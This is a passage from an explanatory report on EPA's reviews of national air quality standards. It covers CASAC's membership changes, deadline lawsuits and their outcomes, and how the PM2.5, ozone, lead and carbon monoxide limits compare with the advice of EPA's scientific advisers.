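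CASAC itself wrote in April 2019 that the evidence on particulate matter "exceeds the expertise" of its members, and asked EPA to bring back the specialist panel or appoint a similar one. It also found that the draft science assessment was not comprehensive or systematic enough and needed substantial revision, and it later made much the same criticism of the ozone draft. Its members disagreed about whether the evidence showed that PM2.5 causes early deaths. EPA did not restore the panel, but in September 2019 it named 12 experts whom the committee could consult.

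EPA said in its defense that it had a legal deadline to meet. The Congressional Research Service noted that some members of Congress and interest groups had long criticized the agency for finishing late, while others doubted that hurried reviews could reflect the latest science.

Despite these complaints, a new CASAC, appointed under President Biden, accepted the ozone science assessment in November 2022 as an adequate basis for reconsidering the standard. It then criticized EPA's policy assessment for making too little use of the evidence. So EPA can write an acceptable science assessment quickly, although the earlier committee that reviewed the draft clearly struggled without specialist help.

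EPA later kept some of the 2018 changes and reversed others. In its 2024 description of the process, the risk assessment is an appendix to the policy assessment, "as in recent reviews", but each pollutant has a specialist panel. EPA no longer asks CASAC about the economic effects of meeting a standard, because the Administrator could not legally use the answer.

### Advisers and staff since 2025

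In January 2025 EPA dismissed the members of CASAC. The agency told GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, that it wanted to undo the "politicization" of its advisory committees under the previous administration. When the Biden EPA replaced the members in 2021, it gave a similar reason, saying it was correcting deficiencies from President Trump's first term.

The seats then stayed empty for more than a year. EPA asked for nominations in May 2025 and announced a new committee in March 2026. Its chair is Tony Cox, a consultant who also led CASAC during the 2019 dispute over particulate matter. EPA's list of the other six members includes a retina specialist, two officials from state environmental agencies, and employees of a steelmaker and a carbon products company. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reported that none was an academic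 researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee and many had been nominated.

The vacancy came at a bad time for the lead review. EPA had finished the science assessment in January 2024, and the next major document, the policy assessment, normally goes to CASAC in draft. For more than a year there was no committee to review a draft. The vacancy affected the nitrogen dioxide review less, because its draft science assessment was not ready when the members were dismissed. EPA released that draft four months after appointing the new committee.

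In July 2026, the Environmental Protection Network, joined by the Union of Concerned Scientists and former CASAC members, wrote to the new committee to ask for specialist panels in all three ongoing reviews. They cited the 2019 letter, signed by Cox, in which the committee had said it lacked the expertise to work alone. By then the two groups were also reassembling former CASAC members outside the government, according to *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* (Borst, 2026).

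EPA has also broken up the office that wrote the science assessments. In April 2025, when the research office was facing cuts, CHEST (2025), a society of chest physicians, joined two other professional societies in a letter defending the office's work on the assessments. AP (2025) reported in July that EPA was eliminating the office and replacing it with a smaller one, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The formal reorganization began on September 22, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

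The office once employed more than 1,100 scientists, and over 325 staff had left by the time of the announcement, according to EHN's *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office*. These figures cover all of the office's research, from drinking water to toxic chemicals, so they don't show how many of the people who write air quality assessments have left. EPA moved some staff to its air program and denied that the changes would affect the quality of its science, according to DCReport (2025).

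The 14-chapter nitrogen dioxide draft is the best evidence so far that EPA can still produce a full science assessment. But staff had written preliminary chapters by the autumn of 2024, before any of the cuts, and EPA then took about 20 months to release the draft. The loss of staff and the empty committee could each account for some of that time. The carbon monoxide, sulfur dioxide and particulate matter assessments will be a harder test, because EPA has yet to begin them and will have to write them without its old research office.

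## What do deadline suits achieve, and what happens when nobody brings one?

A deadline suit asks a court to order EPA to finish an overdue review by a fixed date. These suits have made EPA complete reviews it had abandoned and finish others months earlier than it wanted. But the court can't tell EPA what to decide. Environmental groups bring nearly all these suits, and since 2025 they have largely stopped suing over late reviews because they expect to dislike the results.

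### How a deadline suit works

The Clean Air Act lets "any person" sue the EPA Administrator for failing to perform a non-discretionary duty. The plaintiff gives EPA 60 days' notice, then files in a federal district (trial) court. Challenges to the content of a national standard go to the D.C. Circuit instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Historical Court Decisions Shaping EPA's Program Under the Clean Air Act* (2014). A judge can order EPA to pay a winning plaintiff's legal costs, which makes it cheaper for environmental groups to keep suing.

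EPA rarely denies missing a deadline. It admitted being late in suits over particulate matter, lead, carbon monoxide and ozone, so the parties disputed only the new date. In each case the judge considered EPA's proposed schedule and set a date without a trial.

Both sides know that EPA will lose on the question of lateness, so they often negotiate a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce as a court order. EPA has to announce the proposed decree in the Federal Register and let outsiders comment before the judge approves it. For example, EPA's *Consent Decree Establishing Schedule for Final ISA, and Proposed and Final Rulemakings* (2017) set dates for the primary standards for both nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. The sulfur dioxide review that ended in 2019 therefore had a court schedule too. Counting that review, EPA finished at least 12 of the 27 reviews since 1980 after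 a suit or under a court schedule.

Court-ordered dates can change. If EPA and the plaintiffs agree on an extension, a judge has little reason to refuse. In November 2023, for example, 13 months after a judge set the schedule, EPA and the plaintiffs postponed the proposed decision on two secondary standards, according to EPA's *Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2) and Sulfur Dioxide (SO2) Secondary Standards*. If the plaintiffs object, EPA has to show exceptional circumstances.

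### The impossibility test

Congress set the five-year deadline, so a judge can't extend it just because EPA asks. But courts don't order anyone to do the impossible, so judges have asked whether EPA could finish earlier than it proposes, and EPA has a "heavy burden" of showing that it couldn't. In *American Lung Association v. Browner* (1994), a federal district judge in Arizona held that wanting to study the evidence for longer is not enough, because "further study will always make everything better".

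The carbon monoxide case shows how the test works. EPA called for new research in September 2007 and proposed to finish in October 2012, five years and one month later. It didn't try to prove that a faster schedule was impossible.

In *Order re Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2008), Judge Jeffrey White of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared EPA's proposed schedule for its carbon monoxide review with its timetables for other pollutants. EPA wanted 23.5 months to write a first draft of the science assessment, but had allowed 16.5 for particulate matter. It wanted 27 months for the policy assessment and the rulemaking, but its timetables for other pollutants allowed as little as 12.5. EPA also said that it had several other reviews to do at the same time. White replied that the law requires this, and gave the agency until May 13, 2011, 44 months after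 the call for research.

The test is less strict in practice than it sounds. If EPA rushes a standard, the D.C. Circuit may strike it down, and if a date is impossible to meet, EPA will ask for an extension. Even the judge in the lead case, who found that EPA had "blatantly disregarded" the five-year rule, gave the agency another three years.

### A court can't tell EPA what to decide

The Second Circuit set this limit in 1989, in the sulfur oxides case *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas*. It reasoned that under the Act, a district court can enforce a duty that leaves EPA no choice, but only the D.C. Circuit can review how EPA uses its judgment. An order to revise a standard would be meaningless unless it also specified how, and a district judge would then be ruling on questions that belong to EPA and the D.C. Circuit. The Second Circuit admitted that its distinction was "somewhat artificial".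 But if district courts couldn't order a decision at all, EPA could escape review by never making one.

The plaintiffs in that case got very little out of it. They wanted a standard that would protect against acid rain. In April 1988 EPA proposed to leave the standards unchanged because it thought regulating acid rain would be "premature and unwise". The Second Circuit held that once EPA made a final decision, the plaintiffs would have everything a deadline suit could give them, even if the decision was "egregiously wrong". In 1993, eight years after they sued, EPA kept the secondary standard.

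Judge Mahoney dissented, pointing out that EPA could meet such a deadline by announcing that no revision was appropriate for the time being. Mahoney thought the groups should have petitioned EPA to revise the standard and then challenged any refusal in the D.C. Circuit. That court has power over the content of the standard, but EPA has no fixed date for answering a petition and could take years.

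Mahoney was right that a deadline guarantees very little about the result. EPA finished at least 12 reviews after a suit or under a court schedule. Of the 12 that can be identified, it changed the standard in five and kept it in seven.

### Particulate matter: a new limit in 1997

The American Lung Association, a health charity, thought the particulate matter standard was too weak. In a complaint filed on February 28, 1994, it proposed an 18-month schedule for a new review, which would have met the deadline at the end of 1995. EPA announced six weeks later that it was starting a review, and asked for time until December 1, 1998. Mining and steel groups joined the case to argue that the existing standard was too strict.

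Judge Marquez ruled on October 6, 1994. EPA had last revised the standard in 1987, so its plan would have stretched a five-year interval to 11 years. Marquez accepted most of EPA's estimates of how long each step would take, but removed parts of the plan that the law didn't require, including a review by the White House budget office, several rounds of comments from CASAC on early drafts, and 30 of the 90 days set aside for public comment. The new deadline was January 31, 1997.

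EPA proposed new limits on December 13, 1996 and published its final decision on July 18, 1997, according to EPA's *Particulate Matter (PM) Air Quality Standards*. The decision came five and a half months after the date in the 1994 order, but 16 months before the date EPA had asked for. It created the first limits on PM2.5, and opponents fought it in court until March 2002.

### Lead: a tenfold cut in 2008

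Leslie and Jack Warden of Herculaneum, Missouri, and the Missouri Coalition for the Environment sued EPA on May 27, 2004. EPA began a new review of the lead standard that November, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer in WashU's *Federal court's decision an important victory in battle to protect public health*.

The plaintiffs asked for a final decision by May 30, 2006, and EPA asked for June 26, 2009. A trade association of battery recyclers joined the case and supported EPA's schedule but wanted a slightly longer comment period. Judge Richard Webber ruled on September 14, 2005, after some of the plaintiffs' proposed dates had already passed, and found both schedules unworkable. His *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2005) set a final deadline of September 1, 2008, with earlier deadlines for drafts of the science survey, the staff paper and the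 proposed rule.

EPA had argued that the court had no power to set deadlines for steps the Clean Air Act doesn't mention, such as the staff paper, but Webber set one anyway. That deadline became important in 2007, when EPA decided to stop writing staff papers. EPA planned to replace this one with an "advance notice of proposed rulemaking", an early announcement of the options it was considering, and asked for an extra month. The plaintiffs objected that the new process gave political appointees a larger role at the expense of scientists.

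Webber refused the request without ruling on which process was better, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* (2007). EPA had chosen to change its process, and Webber held that a voluntary choice is not an exceptional circumstance. EPA still had to produce the staff paper by November 1, 2007. In December it also published the advance notice, which CASAC called "entirely unsuitable and inadequate" for writing a rule.

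Extensions were easier to get when the plaintiffs agreed. In April 2008 Webber granted a joint request to move the final deadline to September 15, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice of Electronic Filing* (2008). A second order on July 1 moved it to October, and EPA gave the public more time to comment, according to its *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008).

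On October 16, 2008, EPA cut the limit for lead in air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter. Companies had fought any tightening, and at one point argued that lead no longer belonged on the list of six pollutants because refiners had taken it out of gasoline. Legal Planet's *DC Circuit upholds air pollution standards for lead* (2010) notes that the cut passed White House review under President George W. Bush, and takes this as a sign that the old limit was clearly inadequate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the new limit in May 2010.

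The lead suit is the best evidence that deadline suits can get a standard updated. EPA began a review within six months of the suit and cut the limit by 90% four years later, the first change in 30 years. The court order made EPA look at evidence that strongly supported a cut, though it didn't require one.

### Ozone: a date the White House couldn't move

The ozone suit followed a failed attempt to change the standard outside the regular cycle. In 2008 EPA set the limit at 75 parts per billion, although a CASAC panel had unanimously recommended between 60 and 70. EPA agreed in 2009 to reconsider, and proposed a stricter limit in January 2010. It later sent a final version to the White House, but President Obama decided to wait for the next regular review, according to the Congressional Research Service. EPA then missed the March 2013 deadline for that review.

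The American Lung Association, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club sued in June 2013. They openly wanted stricter smog limits, and in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court asked to order deadline for action on overdue smog standards*, they cited EPA estimates that such limits could save up to 12,000 lives a year. But they told the court that they "do not, and cannot" ask for a particular standard, only for a date.

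In its brief, EPA (2014) admitted missing the deadline. It blamed the amount of new research and a new method of simulating ozone levels that CASAC had recommended, which meant redoing all of its exposure and health analyses. By then the two sides' proposed dates for a final decision were only about six weeks apart, with the plaintiffs asking for October 1, 2015, and EPA for November 15.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for the plaintiffs on April 30, 2014, a day after the hearing. She wrote in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014) that EPA had offered "gross generalities" instead of a project plan with internal deadlines. EPA hadn't explained how it estimated the time it needed to review public comments, or asked CASAC how long its advice would take. She ordered EPA to issue a proposal by December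 1, 2014 and a final decision by October 1, 2015.

EPA signed the decision on October 1, 2015, the last day allowed, and lowered the limit to 70 parts per billion. The lawsuit gained only six weeks. The order was probably more useful as protection against another postponement, since the White House could no longer tell EPA to wait.

### How much time do the suits save?

The table compares the date EPA requested in each of the four contested cases with the date it actually finished.

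| Review | EPA asked for | Court's original deadline | EPA finished | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter | Dec 1, 1998 | Jan 31, 1997 | Jul 18, 1997 | 16 months |
| Lead | Jun 26, 2009 | Sep 1, 2008 | Oct 16, 2008 | 8 months |
| Carbon monoxide | Oct 2012 | May 13, 2011 | Aug 31, 2011 | About 13 months |
| Ozone | Nov 15, 2015 | Oct 1, 2015 | Oct 1, 2015 | 6 weeks |

In three of the four cases, EPA finished between six weeks and five and a half months after the court's original deadline. Even so, it finished every review before the date it had requested.

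These figures probably understate what the suits achieved, because EPA drew up its proposed schedules after it had been sued. Without a suit, it might not have had a schedule at all, as the lead case suggests. But EPA can finish a review without a court order if the administration wants a decision. It has sometimes finished reviews with no known suit, including the 2020 ozone review, which was only two months late.

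### The "sue and settle" objection

Critics of deadline suits say that they let environmental groups and a sympathetic EPA set the agency's priorities in private, which they call "sue and settle". Yeatman, who also compiled the Competitive Enterprise Institute's counts of missed deadlines, makes this argument in detail in *Deadline Citizen Suits*, saying that Congress gave EPA far more deadlines than it could meet. EPA is therefore always breaking the law somewhere, and any group can choose which breach to take to court. Once a judge sets a date, EPA has to move staff from other work to that task.

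In this explanation, Congress is at fault, whereas the institute claims that EPA simply has the wrong priorities. The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments added 338 requirements with deadlines, but EPA's budget in 2012 was 13% smaller than in 1990 after inflation.

Yeatman also objects to who takes part in the settlements. Yeatman found 75 settlements over missed Clean Air Act deadlines from 1997 to 2013, and environmental organizations were parties to 74 of them. States usually have no say in these settlements, although they have to write and carry out the plans for meeting a new standard. The number of settlements rose from 8 in President Bush's second term to 47 in President Obama's first. This could mean that EPA had become more willing to settle or, as Yeatman acknowledges, that groups filed more suits.

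The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these settlements in *Environmental Litigation* (2014). It found that nine of the 32 major rules EPA issued over a five-year period followed settlements of deadline suits. The settlements set schedules, but none determined a rule's content. The office concluded that the suits had a limited effect on EPA's rulemaking.

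The history of the air quality reviews partly supports that reply. EPA didn't settle the suits over particulate matter, lead or ozone. It argued for later dates and lost. Industry groups took part in two of those cases. States can also bring deadline suits, as six did over sulfur oxides in 1985.

Outsiders can also object to a settlement before a judge approves it, though this may not help them much. In its *Order Granting Joint Motion to Approve and Enter Consent Decree*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered and overruled objections to a settlement between EPA and two environmental groups.

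The complaint about priorities is harder to dismiss. From 2021 to 2025 EPA finished only one thorough review, of secondary standards, and that review had a court schedule. The lead review, which had no known court schedule, stalled. Lead damages children's brains, so few people would choose to put it behind a review of harm to ecosystems. The court schedule may not be the only reason EPA finished the secondary standards first, but it was a strong incentive.

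Yeatman suggests that judges should consider all of EPA's overdue duties together when deciding how quickly it can complete one of them. White rejected a similar argument in the carbon monoxide case. If judges accepted it, EPA could justify almost any delay by pointing to its other delays. Alternatively, Yeatman suggests that Congress remove some of the deadlines, which would at least make someone decide openly which reviews matter most.

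### Why environmental groups stopped suing

In April 2026 the law firm Jenner & Block found no pending suits over the late reviews of the ozone, lead, sulfur dioxide or carbon monoxide standards. The firm attributed this to environmental groups wanting to avoid decisions they would consider unfavorable.

Their choice makes sense because the old standard stays in force while a review is late, so a group that wants a stricter limit keeps the existing one by waiting. If it sues and wins, EPA might keep the limit or weaken it, and the D.C. Circuit would defer heavily to the agency's reading of the science. The new decision would also restart the five-year clock, at least as most recent plaintiffs count it. The groups had good reason to expect a bad result in 2026, since EPA had asked a court to strike down its own PM2.5 limit and had appointed a science committee with no academic researchers.

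If the evidence already supports a stricter limit, waiting to sue leaves people breathing air that the law should treat as unsafe. The next administration may also be no more sympathetic. The 2008 lead decision is the best argument for suing even an unsympathetic administration, because it came from one that environmental groups didn't trust. But the case for cutting the lead limit was unusually strong, and EPA had a panel of specialists advising it.

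Plaintiffs seem to choose cases by the decision they expect rather than by how late the review is. The carbon monoxide review has been overdue since 2016, yet nobody sued over it during the Biden administration, when the Center for Biological Diversity sued over nitrogen dioxide and over secondary standards. Fear of the current administration therefore can't explain every missing suit. EPA has never tightened the carbon monoxide limits it set in 1971, so plaintiffs probably saw little to gain from another review.

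Industry groups could also bring deadline suits, since the law allows anyone to sue, but the settlements Yeatman collected suggest that they almost never do. A company that likes the current limit benefits from delay. A company that wants a weaker limit can lobby a friendly administration to start a review, or wait until a friendly administration takes office.

### Moving the nitrogen dioxide decision to 2029

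The nitrogen dioxide review still has a court-ordered schedule because the Center for Biological Diversity sued before the change of administration and EPA settled. EPA's *Nitrogen Dioxide (NO2) Primary Standards* lists the resulting consent decree as governing the current review's timeline.

The parties agreed to the decree on October 28, 2024, eight days before the presidential election. The law firm Mitchell Williams gives its three deadlines:

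- September 30, 2026 for the final science assessment
- January 17, 2028 for a proposed decision
- November 10, 2028 for the final decision

The deadline for the final decision fell three days after the 2028 presidential election, so the Trump administration would have made the decision before leaving office. On July 30, 2026 the two sides filed a modified decree that moved the final decision to 2029 and pushed back the proposed decision too. Ryan Maher, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told Guillén that the group didn't expect this administration to do "anything responsible" with the standard. Maher said it was "better to hope for a more favorable future administration".

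EPA was also unlikely to finish the science assessment by September 30, 2026. It released the draft on July 17, which left less than 11 weeks for CASAC's review, public comment and revisions. Even in the hurried ozone review of 2020, CASAC's review alone took longer than that. Maher mentioned changes only to the two later deadlines.

The new agreement is an unusual example of sue and settle. An environmental group and EPA again set the agency's timetable between themselves, but this time they agreed to postpone a decision that was already three years overdue. Because the group modified the decree instead of dropping the case, the next administration will take office with a court date for at least one overdue review.

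### A suit with a predictable result

Environmental groups were still willing to sue the same administration when they knew what a win would bring. On April 13, 2026, for example, health and environmental groups sued over the 2024 PM2.5 limit, asking the court to make EPA designate within 150 days which areas met it.

This suit carried much less risk than one over a late review. EPA only had to compare air measurements with an existing limit, not reconsider how much pollution is safe. The plaintiffs' main risk was that the D.C. Circuit would strike down the limit, but the court upheld it in June 2026.

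A month later, on July 17, a federal judge in California ordered EPA to make the designations by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The plaintiffs included 17 health, community and environmental groups, 10 states, the District of Columbia, New York City and Harris County, Texas. The order came only three months after the first groups sued, but it set a deadline about five months later than those groups had requested.

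The order came 13 days before the filing that postponed the nitrogen dioxide decision. It doesn't cover the overdue thorough review of particulate matter.

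## Does finishing a review bring the standard up to date?

Finishing a review doesn't always bring the standard up to date. In December 2020 EPA finished its reviews of ozone and particulate matter by the statutory deadline and kept the existing limits for both. Within three years, most of its science advisers had called for stricter limits on both. A standard can also be up to date when its review is late. The next particulate matter review has been overdue since December 2025, but the annual PM2.5 limit is within the range most advisers recommended, because EPA tightened it between reviews.

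Reviewing a standard on time is therefore different from keeping it current, meaning at the level its legal test would yield on today's evidence. Anyone can check whether a review was on time, but it is harder to judge whether a standard is current, because the legal test leaves the Administrator a lot of discretion. Two Administrators applied the same test to PM2.5 and arrived at limits of 12 micrograms per cubic meter in 2020 and 9 in 2024.

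### Keeping the PM2.5 limit at 12

In EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020), Andrew Wheeler, the Administrator under President Trump, kept the annual limit at 12, the level from the previous review. EPA's staff had concluded that the evidence called that limit into question and supported considering a lower one, according to EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024). Most, but not all, CASAC members wanted to keep the limit at 12.

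The committee disagreed mainly about epidemiological studies, which compare illness and death among people who breathe different amounts of pollution. Members who wanted to keep the limit thought that confounding (other differences between those people) or errors in the data could explain the results. They added that studies of past pollution cuts hadn't clearly shown that deaths fell afterwards. The other members thought it "highly unlikely" that such problems could explain so many studies from different places using different methods. They also pointed to studies that still found harm after excluding everyone exposed to more than 12.

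Wheeler largely agreed with the members who wanted to keep the limit. EPA gave three main reasons:

- Laboratory experiments had consistently harmed blood vessel function in volunteers only at two-hour exposures of about 149 or more. Where the air met the existing standards, two-hour levels almost never exceeded 32.
- An epidemiological study is most informative around its average pollution level, where most of its data lie. Of 21 key US studies that used ground monitors, 19 had averages of 12 or more, and the average across the studies was 13.5.
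- No study had shown that cutting pollution improved health in places that already met the limit. The lowest starting level in a study that did find an improvement was 13.2.

EPA had also modeled the risk in 47 urban areas. It estimated that if their air just met the existing standards, long-term exposure to PM2.5 would cause 16,000 to 17,000 deaths a year from ischemic heart disease. Lowering the annual limit to 11 would reduce the health risks by 7–9%, lowering it to 10 by 14–18%, and lowering it to 9 by 21–27%. Wheeler gave these estimates little weight because they relied on the epidemiology he doubted.

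The decision also relied on old evidence, which shows that a standard can be behind the science on the day EPA finishes reviewing it. EPA's science assessment covered research published up to March 2017, plus a few papers from later that year, so it was about three years out of date when Wheeler made the decision. This undermined the argument that nobody had found benefits from cutting pollution below 12. EPA later cited three studies, dated 2018, 2019 and 2020, which suggested that health also improved in places where pollution started below 12 and fell further, but they came out too late for the assessment.

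### Lowering it to 9

In June 2021 EPA announced that it would reconsider the decision. Its new Administrator, Michael Regan, had the staff write a supplement to the science assessment, and it came out in May 2022. Several of the new studies used statistical methods designed to deal with confounding, and so provided the kind of evidence that the doubters on CASAC had said was missing. One of them, from 2021, followed older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance program, and found that death rates rose with long-term exposure to PM2.5.

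By then Regan had replaced most of CASAC and restored its specialist panel. In a draft letter released in early February 2022, the committee called the existing standard inadequate, according to EDF's *EPA Science Advisory Committee Draft Letter Recommends EPA Strengthen Particulate Pollution Standard* (2022). CASAC (2022) sent EPA its final comments on the draft supplement on March 18.

All the members agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended a limit of 8 to 10, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. New membership doesn't fully explain the change in advice. The D.C. Circuit noted that two members had served in both reviews, and that one of them had supported 12 the first time but now thought it inadequate. That member recommended 10 to 11.

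Regan set the limit at 9, in the middle of the majority's range. He chose a number slightly below the average pollution level in the key US study where that average was lowest, rather than averaging across studies. That study was new and had an average of 9.3. EPA had used similar methods in 1997, 2006 and 2012. Regan also gave more weight than Wheeler did to studies that estimate exposure by combining monitor readings with satellite data and computer models.

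### New evidence or a new judgment?

EPA attributed the change to both the new studies and the change of method, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. Among the US studies in the 2019 science assessment, the lowest average was 9.9 for those that used only ground monitors and 10.7 for those that also used models. Regan's method would therefore have put the limit somewhat below 9.9 even without the new studies. Those studies lowered the method's starting point by only 0.6, so most of the drop from 12 to 9 came from the change of method.

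That calculation may understate the role of the new research, which also gave Regan better reasons to trust epidemiology. EPA wrote that it would be "pure speculation" to guess whether Wheeler would have decided differently with the same studies.

Both methods have weaknesses. An average across studies depends partly on how dirty the air was when researchers collected their data. US PM2.5 levels have fallen by 42% since 2000, so older studies tend to pull the average up even if newer ones find harm in cleaner air. Under Regan's method, the limit will have to keep falling for as long as new studies find harm, because their averages will drop as the air gets cleaner. Researchers haven't found a level at which the harm stops, although they are less sure how risk changes with exposure below about 8.

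Industry comments published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that keeping 12 was still a "valid, health protective option" because of weaknesses in the evidence on places that already met that limit. The D.C. Circuit upheld 9 but said it wasn't necessarily "the only permissible judgment on this record". The Kentucky and West Virginia Attorneys General (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling.

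If the law permits a range of standards, any standard within that range can be up to date. By early 2022 all of EPA's science advisers put the top of the range at 11 or lower, so there is a strong case that 12 was out of date. The case is weaker for December 2020, when most of the advisers at the time still supported 12, though EPA's staff already thought there was reason to go lower.

### What did the wait cost?

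EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Ambient Air Quality Standards* (2024) estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. It valued the health benefits that year at $22 billion to $46 billion and put the costs at about $590 million.

EPA published the new limit a little over three years after Wheeler decided to keep the old one. If each year of delay led to as many deaths as the limit would prevent in 2032, the whole delay led to up to about 14,000 deaths. But that assumes EPA would have chosen 9 in 2020, which few of its advisers at the time would have recommended. Measured from early 2022, when CASAC agreed that 12 was too high, the delay was about two years, which would mean up to 9,000 deaths.

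These figures are very rough. The 4,500 is the top of EPA's range, and the number of deaths prevented would vary from year to year as areas cleaned up their air. Some of the two years was unavoidable, since EPA had to propose a limit and answer nearly 700,000 public comments. But the estimates leave out any later delay in carrying out the new limit, and a court has had to order EPA to designate the areas that fail it.

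### Ozone: the same science, different advice

The ozone review that ended in March 2008 was more than five years late, and the new limit of 75 parts per billion was still above the 60 to 70 that CASAC's panel recommended. EPA didn't lower the limit to 70, the top of that range, until October 2015.

The next review was much closer to on time. In February 2020 CASAC recommended no change, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and EPA kept the limit at 70 that December. But by June 2023, after President Biden's EPA had replaced most of the committee, a majority of CASAC wanted a limit of 55 to 60.

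New research explains less of this change than it does for PM2.5, since the new committee had accepted the 2020 science assessment. It objected mainly to how EPA's staff, who still supported 70, used the evidence. It thought the staff relied too heavily on risk modeling and on experiments in which volunteers breathed ozone, and it wanted more attention to epidemiology, animal studies, and the risks to children and outdoor workers. Its draft report said EPA's approach could "substantially" underestimate the risk to public health.

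EPA dropped the reconsideration two months later without deciding between the staff's view and the committee's. States, health organizations and environmental groups had already challenged the 2020 decision in court. In February 2024 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA at the agency's request and left the limit of 70 in force.

The ozone limit is therefore less clearly out of date. Two committees read much the same evidence and disagreed by at least 10 parts per billion, and the staff sided with the earlier one. But EPA has gone three and a half years without adopting the newer advice or formally explaining why it disagrees.

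### Carbon monoxide: neglected, but perhaps not out of date

EPA finished reviews of its carbon monoxide standards in 1985, 1994 and 2011, and each time it kept the health-based limits it had set in 1971.

There is a reasonable case that the limits are still appropriate. EPA kept them under Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama, so the outcome didn't depend on which party was in power. EPA made the 2011 decision after a court had forced it to finish the review, so it couldn't keep the limits by doing nothing.

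But three decisions to keep a limit don't prove that the limit was right, as the PM2.5 decision of 2020 shows. The latest of the three is also 15 years old. EPA left its lead limit alone for 30 years and then cut it by 90%, so a limit's age is a poor guide to whether it still protects people. EPA has clearly neglected the carbon monoxide review, but nobody can tell whether the limits are out of date until someone assesses the research published since the last review.

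### When keeping a standard is the right result

A simple measure of whether reviews keep standards current is how often they lead to a change. EPA kept the existing standard in 15 of the 27 reviews it has finished since 1980, which might suggest that more than half achieved nothing.

A review can succeed without changing the standard, since EPA is supposed to make each limit neither more nor less strict than necessary. If new research confirms the old number, EPA should keep it. For example, when Regan tightened the limit on PM2.5, he kept the one on PM10, which covers particles up to 10 micrometers across. CASAC hadn't advised changing the PM10 limit, and EPA found that the new evidence didn't call it into question.

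This objection seems right, and counting revisions also has the opposite flaw. It would treat the 2008 ozone decision as a success because EPA changed the limit, even though the new one was weaker than every level the advisers had recommended.

### A better measure: the gap between advice and the limit

A more useful measure would compare the limit in force with the range that most of EPA's expert advisers recommend. The size of the gap is the distance from the limit to the nearest end of that range. Its duration is the time from the advice until EPA adopts a limit within the range, or until newer advice supports the existing limit. Keeping a standard then counts as a failure only if it falls outside the recommended range.

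| Standard | Limit in force | Range advisers supported | Gap | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 2008 | 75 ppb | 60–70 (unanimous) | 5 ppb | At least 7 years 7 months |
| PM2.5, annual | 12 µg/m³ | 8–10 (majority) | 2 µg/m³ | About 2 years |
| PM2.5, 24-hour | 35 µg/m³ | 25–30 (majority) | 5 µg/m³ | More than 4½ years so far |
| Ozone, since 2023 | 70 ppb | 55–60 (majority) | 10 ppb | About 3½ years so far |

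"ppb" means parts per billion and "µg/m³" means micrograms per cubic meter. The first ozone gap starts at EPA's March 2008 decision, although the panel had given its advice earlier.

A gap between a standard and CASAC's advice doesn't prove that EPA made a mistake, but it is a reason to examine why the Administrator departed from the advice. In 2022 most CASAC members wanted to lower the 24-hour PM2.5 limit from 35 to between 25 and 30, while a minority wanted to keep it. EPA kept it because it expected the stricter annual limit to hold down daily peaks as well, which may be a good reason. A gap is harder to defend when it lasts for years without any formal decision, as with ozone since 2023.

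The measure also depends on who the advisers are, and the Administrator appoints them. The Biden administration replaced most of the committee, and the second Trump administration dismissed all of its members. An Administrator could close a gap without changing the limit by appointing advisers who support the limit. By this measure, the annual PM2.5 limit had no gap in December 2020, because most of the committee supported keeping it at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. But that committee had said it lacked the expertise to review the evidence without a specialist panel.

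One partial remedy is to record the conclusions of EPA's staff alongside CASAC's. For PM2.5 in 2020, this would have revealed a disagreement that the CASAC majority's view concealed. For ozone in 2023, it would have shown that the case for a stricter limit was more contested than the majority suggested. Publishing the full range of members' views would also help, since even the minority in 2022 wanted an annual PM2.5 limit below 12 µg/m³.

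Any report of the gap should also give the cutoff date for the studies the advisers considered, because a gap of zero means little if they last looked at the research ten years ago. Late reviews weaken the measure most in this respect. Without a recent review there may be no expert range to compare with the limit, and for carbon monoxide the size of the gap is unknown.

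## Do standards without a review deadline go out of date faster?

Standards without a review deadline probably do go out of date faster, though it is hard to separate the effect of a deadline from other differences between programs. Most US limits on chemicals in workplace air have no review deadline and date from about 1971. EPA has finished nearly all its air quality reviews later than the five-year deadline Congress set, but it has still made a new decision on each primary standard every 11 years on average. But workplace limits are also hard to change for reasons unrelated to deadlines, and a review deadline for drinking water limits has led to few changes.

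### Air standards before 1977

Congress gave EPA 120 days in the 1970 law to set its first air quality standards, and EPA published them exactly on time, on April 30, 1971. The same law called for periodic reviews of the science but set no date for them. According to Bachmann, EPA had "little interest in revising" the standards for the first five years, largely because of the work of setting and enforcing them.

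Experts still checked the standards during those years. Health scientists in EPA's research office reviewed them, and the National Academy of Sciences reviewed them in 1974 as part of a study of car emissions that Congress had ordered. Neither found a good reason to change them. EPA did drop one limit, an annual secondary standard for sulfur dioxide, after a copper company sued in 1972. The agency had based that limit on a study of plant damage, but short peaks of pollution had caused the damage, not the long-term average.

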